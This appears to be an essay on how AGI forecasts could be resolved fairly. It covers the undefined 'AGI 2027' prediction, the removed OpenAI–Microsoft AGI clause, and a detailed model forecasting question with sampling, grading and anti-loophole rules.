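Some predictions don't specify who will judge them or by what test. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade this, since the report gives no definition. The report is otherwise unusually conscientious. It grades its own predictions every year, and it counted two of last year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. It also grades a prediction with several conditions on all of them instead of the easiest one,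 but that rule can't help with "AGI 2027", which states no conditions.

Leaving the decision to unnamed experts isn't much better. The prediction market about 2025 would resolve to "yes" only if "industry experts" agreed that weak AGI had arrived, and one trader refused to bet, saying such experts are biased. Metaculus's question about general AI can be decided in three ways: a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses. The second is the weakest, because a developer usually gains from saying yes.

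Aguilera Briones compares this to a safety standard written by the company that has to obey it. The standard may be good, but the public has reason to doubt it. For any AGI threshold, he would ask who wrote it, who profits from the verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it, and who may change the threshold later.

OpenAI and Microsoft faced these questions in a contract. For years, their agreement limited Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the reported $100 billion profit test to their 2023 agreement. On 28 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a new procedure in which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

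OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 whatever the panel decided. The statement didn't specify the panel's members or its test. It mentioned only declarations of AGI by OpenAI, which stood to gain from a verified one, so even a panel of fair experts might never have been asked to assess a system.

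The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its revenue payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a total cap. Microsoft's licence for models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Microsoft published the same terms. Neither statement mentions AGI or the panel, so the end of the clause is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Willison made the same inference that day, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the clause is gone.

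Both companies said they wanted predictability and flexibility, and they changed much else in the agreement, so the difficulty of defining AGI may have been a minor reason for the new terms. But these terms are much easier to apply because they depend on the end of 2030 rather than on whether a system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which lawyers can dispute for years. As 虎嗅网's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) points out, the companies had already removed AGI from these terms when technology executives began announcing in September that it had arrived.

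### A model question

People want to know when AGI will arrive, so a forecasting question has to settle everything except the arrival date in advance. The draft below does this for weak AGI, using the choices that earlier parts of the definition require. Its title is "Will an AI system on sale by 31 December 2028 match the median US professional on most of a random sample of cognitive tasks?"

1. **Administrators.** Three named people run the test. None of them works for an AI company, owns shares in one or has a forecast on the question.
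2. **Task source.** The tasks come from the release of O*NET that is current when the question opens. Before that day, the administrators remove the physical tasks and publish an estimate of how many hours Americans spend on each of the others.
3. **Fresh sample.** In January 2029, the administrators draw 200 tasks at random, so that a task with twice the hours is twice as likely to appear. People who do each task for a living turn it into a new assignment of a typical length, up to one month. If the work involves a client or colleague, a trained person plays that part in the same way for everyone.
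4. **AI systems.** The administrators test one system from each of the three companies that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index on 31 December 2028. They choose each company's highest-ranked system that any business can buy on that day. It does every task through the same interface, with the same settings and no human help.
5. **Comparison group.** Five professionals do each assignment. Each has done that kind of work for pay at least ten times in the past year, or for at least 100 hours. They earn their normal fee, plus a bonus for good work, and use their normal software without generative AI.
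6. **Budget.** The AI system has the same deadline as the professionals. Its work, including all drafts, may cost no more than one professional's fee.
7. **Grading and pass mark.** Three other practitioners rank all the products without knowing who made them, and may not declare ties. The system passes the task if at least two of them place its work above that of at least three of the five professionals.
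8. **Breadth rule.** The system must pass at least 116 of the 200 tasks. Its rate of serious errors, as the graders define them beforehand, may be no more than twice the professionals' rate.
9. **Deadline.** The administrators publish the results by 31 December 2029. The answer is "yes" if at least one system meets every condition, and otherwise "no".
10. **No test.** If the administrators haven't published complete results by then, the question is void and nobody's forecast counts.

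A system must pass at least 116 tasks, rather than the 101 that would make a majority, because a system that can do only half of all such tasks could reach 101 by luck. Such a system has about a 1.4% chance of passing 116 in the sample. If three such systems are tested, the chance that at least one reaches 116 is about 4%. A system that would pass 65% of all tasks has about a 98% chance of reaching 116, so a system that is clearly good enough will rarely fail.

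People who think "most" should mean three-quarters could ask a second question that sets the requirement at 164 tasks, which allows about the same margin for luck. The same test would settle both questions.

There is good evidence that testers can find enough tasks and graders. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, derived more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET and collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. They used only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so they avoided the hardest part of the model question, work with other people. If recent trends continue, they expect the best models to complete most text-based tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030, but only to a "minimally sufficient" quality. A forecaster can't apply those percentages to a question about matching the median professional, which sets a higher pass mark.

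Hiring five professionals for each assignment would cost about $1.7 million if they charged $75 an hour, 180 of the assignments took eight hours on average, and 20 took a full month. The 20 long projects would account for $1.2 million of that. Leaving them out would save most of the money, but it would also leave out the kind of work AI has done worst on in GDPval, and the title would need to mention the exclusion.

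### Closing the loopholes

People with money or reputations at stake will look for ways to get the answer they want. Most of these are easier to block before the question opens than to argue about afterwards.

| Loophole | How the question closes it |
|---|---|
| A developer trains its model on the test | Nobody writes the assignments until the systems are already on sale, and the administrators test the versions sold on 31 December 2028 |
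| A developer tries many times and publishes the best result | The administrators run the test themselves, once for each system |
| A company's staff quietly help | The administrators use an ordinary customer account and publish every instruction |
| Several specialised programs pass as one system | All tasks go through one interface, and no person chooses which program does the work |
| The system refuses a task or crashes | The task counts as failed |
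| A company blocks the test | The administrators record its system as untested and test the next company's instead |
| The professionals secretly use AI | They work on supervised computers |
| Graders recognise the AI's style | An assistant puts all the products into the same format and removes names |
| Someone removes awkward tasks afterwards | The administrators may replace a faulty assignment only before any system or professional has seen it |
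| The index or O*NET disappears | The administrators use the last published version |
| A rule turns out to be ambiguous | The administrators interpret it in writing before seeing results, but can't change any of the numbers |

Drawing the tasks late is probably the most important of these protections. Sarma and colleagues note that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of a benchmark's release, and they recommend unpublished test sets kept under strict control outside the AI companies. The model question goes further, because its test set will not yet exist in 2028 and so cannot leak.

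The rule for a missing test also greatly affects the forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks a system would have an 80% chance of passing if tested, but only a 30% chance that anyone will pay for the test. If a missing test counted as "no", the correct forecast would be 24%, and readers would think the forecaster doubted the AI. If a missing test voids the question instead, the forecaster can answer 80%, and a separate question can cover whether the test will take place.

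Voiding the question if the test isn't run is fair only if the decision to run it doesn't depend on the likely result. A developer paying for the test might go ahead only when it expected its system to pass, and forecasts of "yes" would then score better than they deserved. The money should therefore be in a separate account before the question opens. Funding a test in advance is a lot to ask for a single forecast, but the test would also measure in detail how well AI does professional work, which governments and companies might want to know anyway.

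The deadline also affects how soon forecasts can be checked. Anthony's question stays open until 1 January 2200 unless something settles it sooner, so most of its forecasters could die before learning whether they were right. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to check anyone's record against. A question that closes in 2029 would provide one, whether the answer is yes or no.

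With only five professionals per task, a system slightly worse than the median will often pass a task by luck, and this is hard to fix at a reasonable cost. A system at the 90th percentile on 40% of tasks and at the 45th on the rest, like the one in the earlier example, would pass about 64% of the sample and get a "yes". More professionals per task would help only a little, because the 45th percentile is so close to the 50th. The administrators should therefore publish how many of the five professionals each system beat on every task, so that readers can see whether a "yes" came mostly from clear wins or from many three-to-two results.
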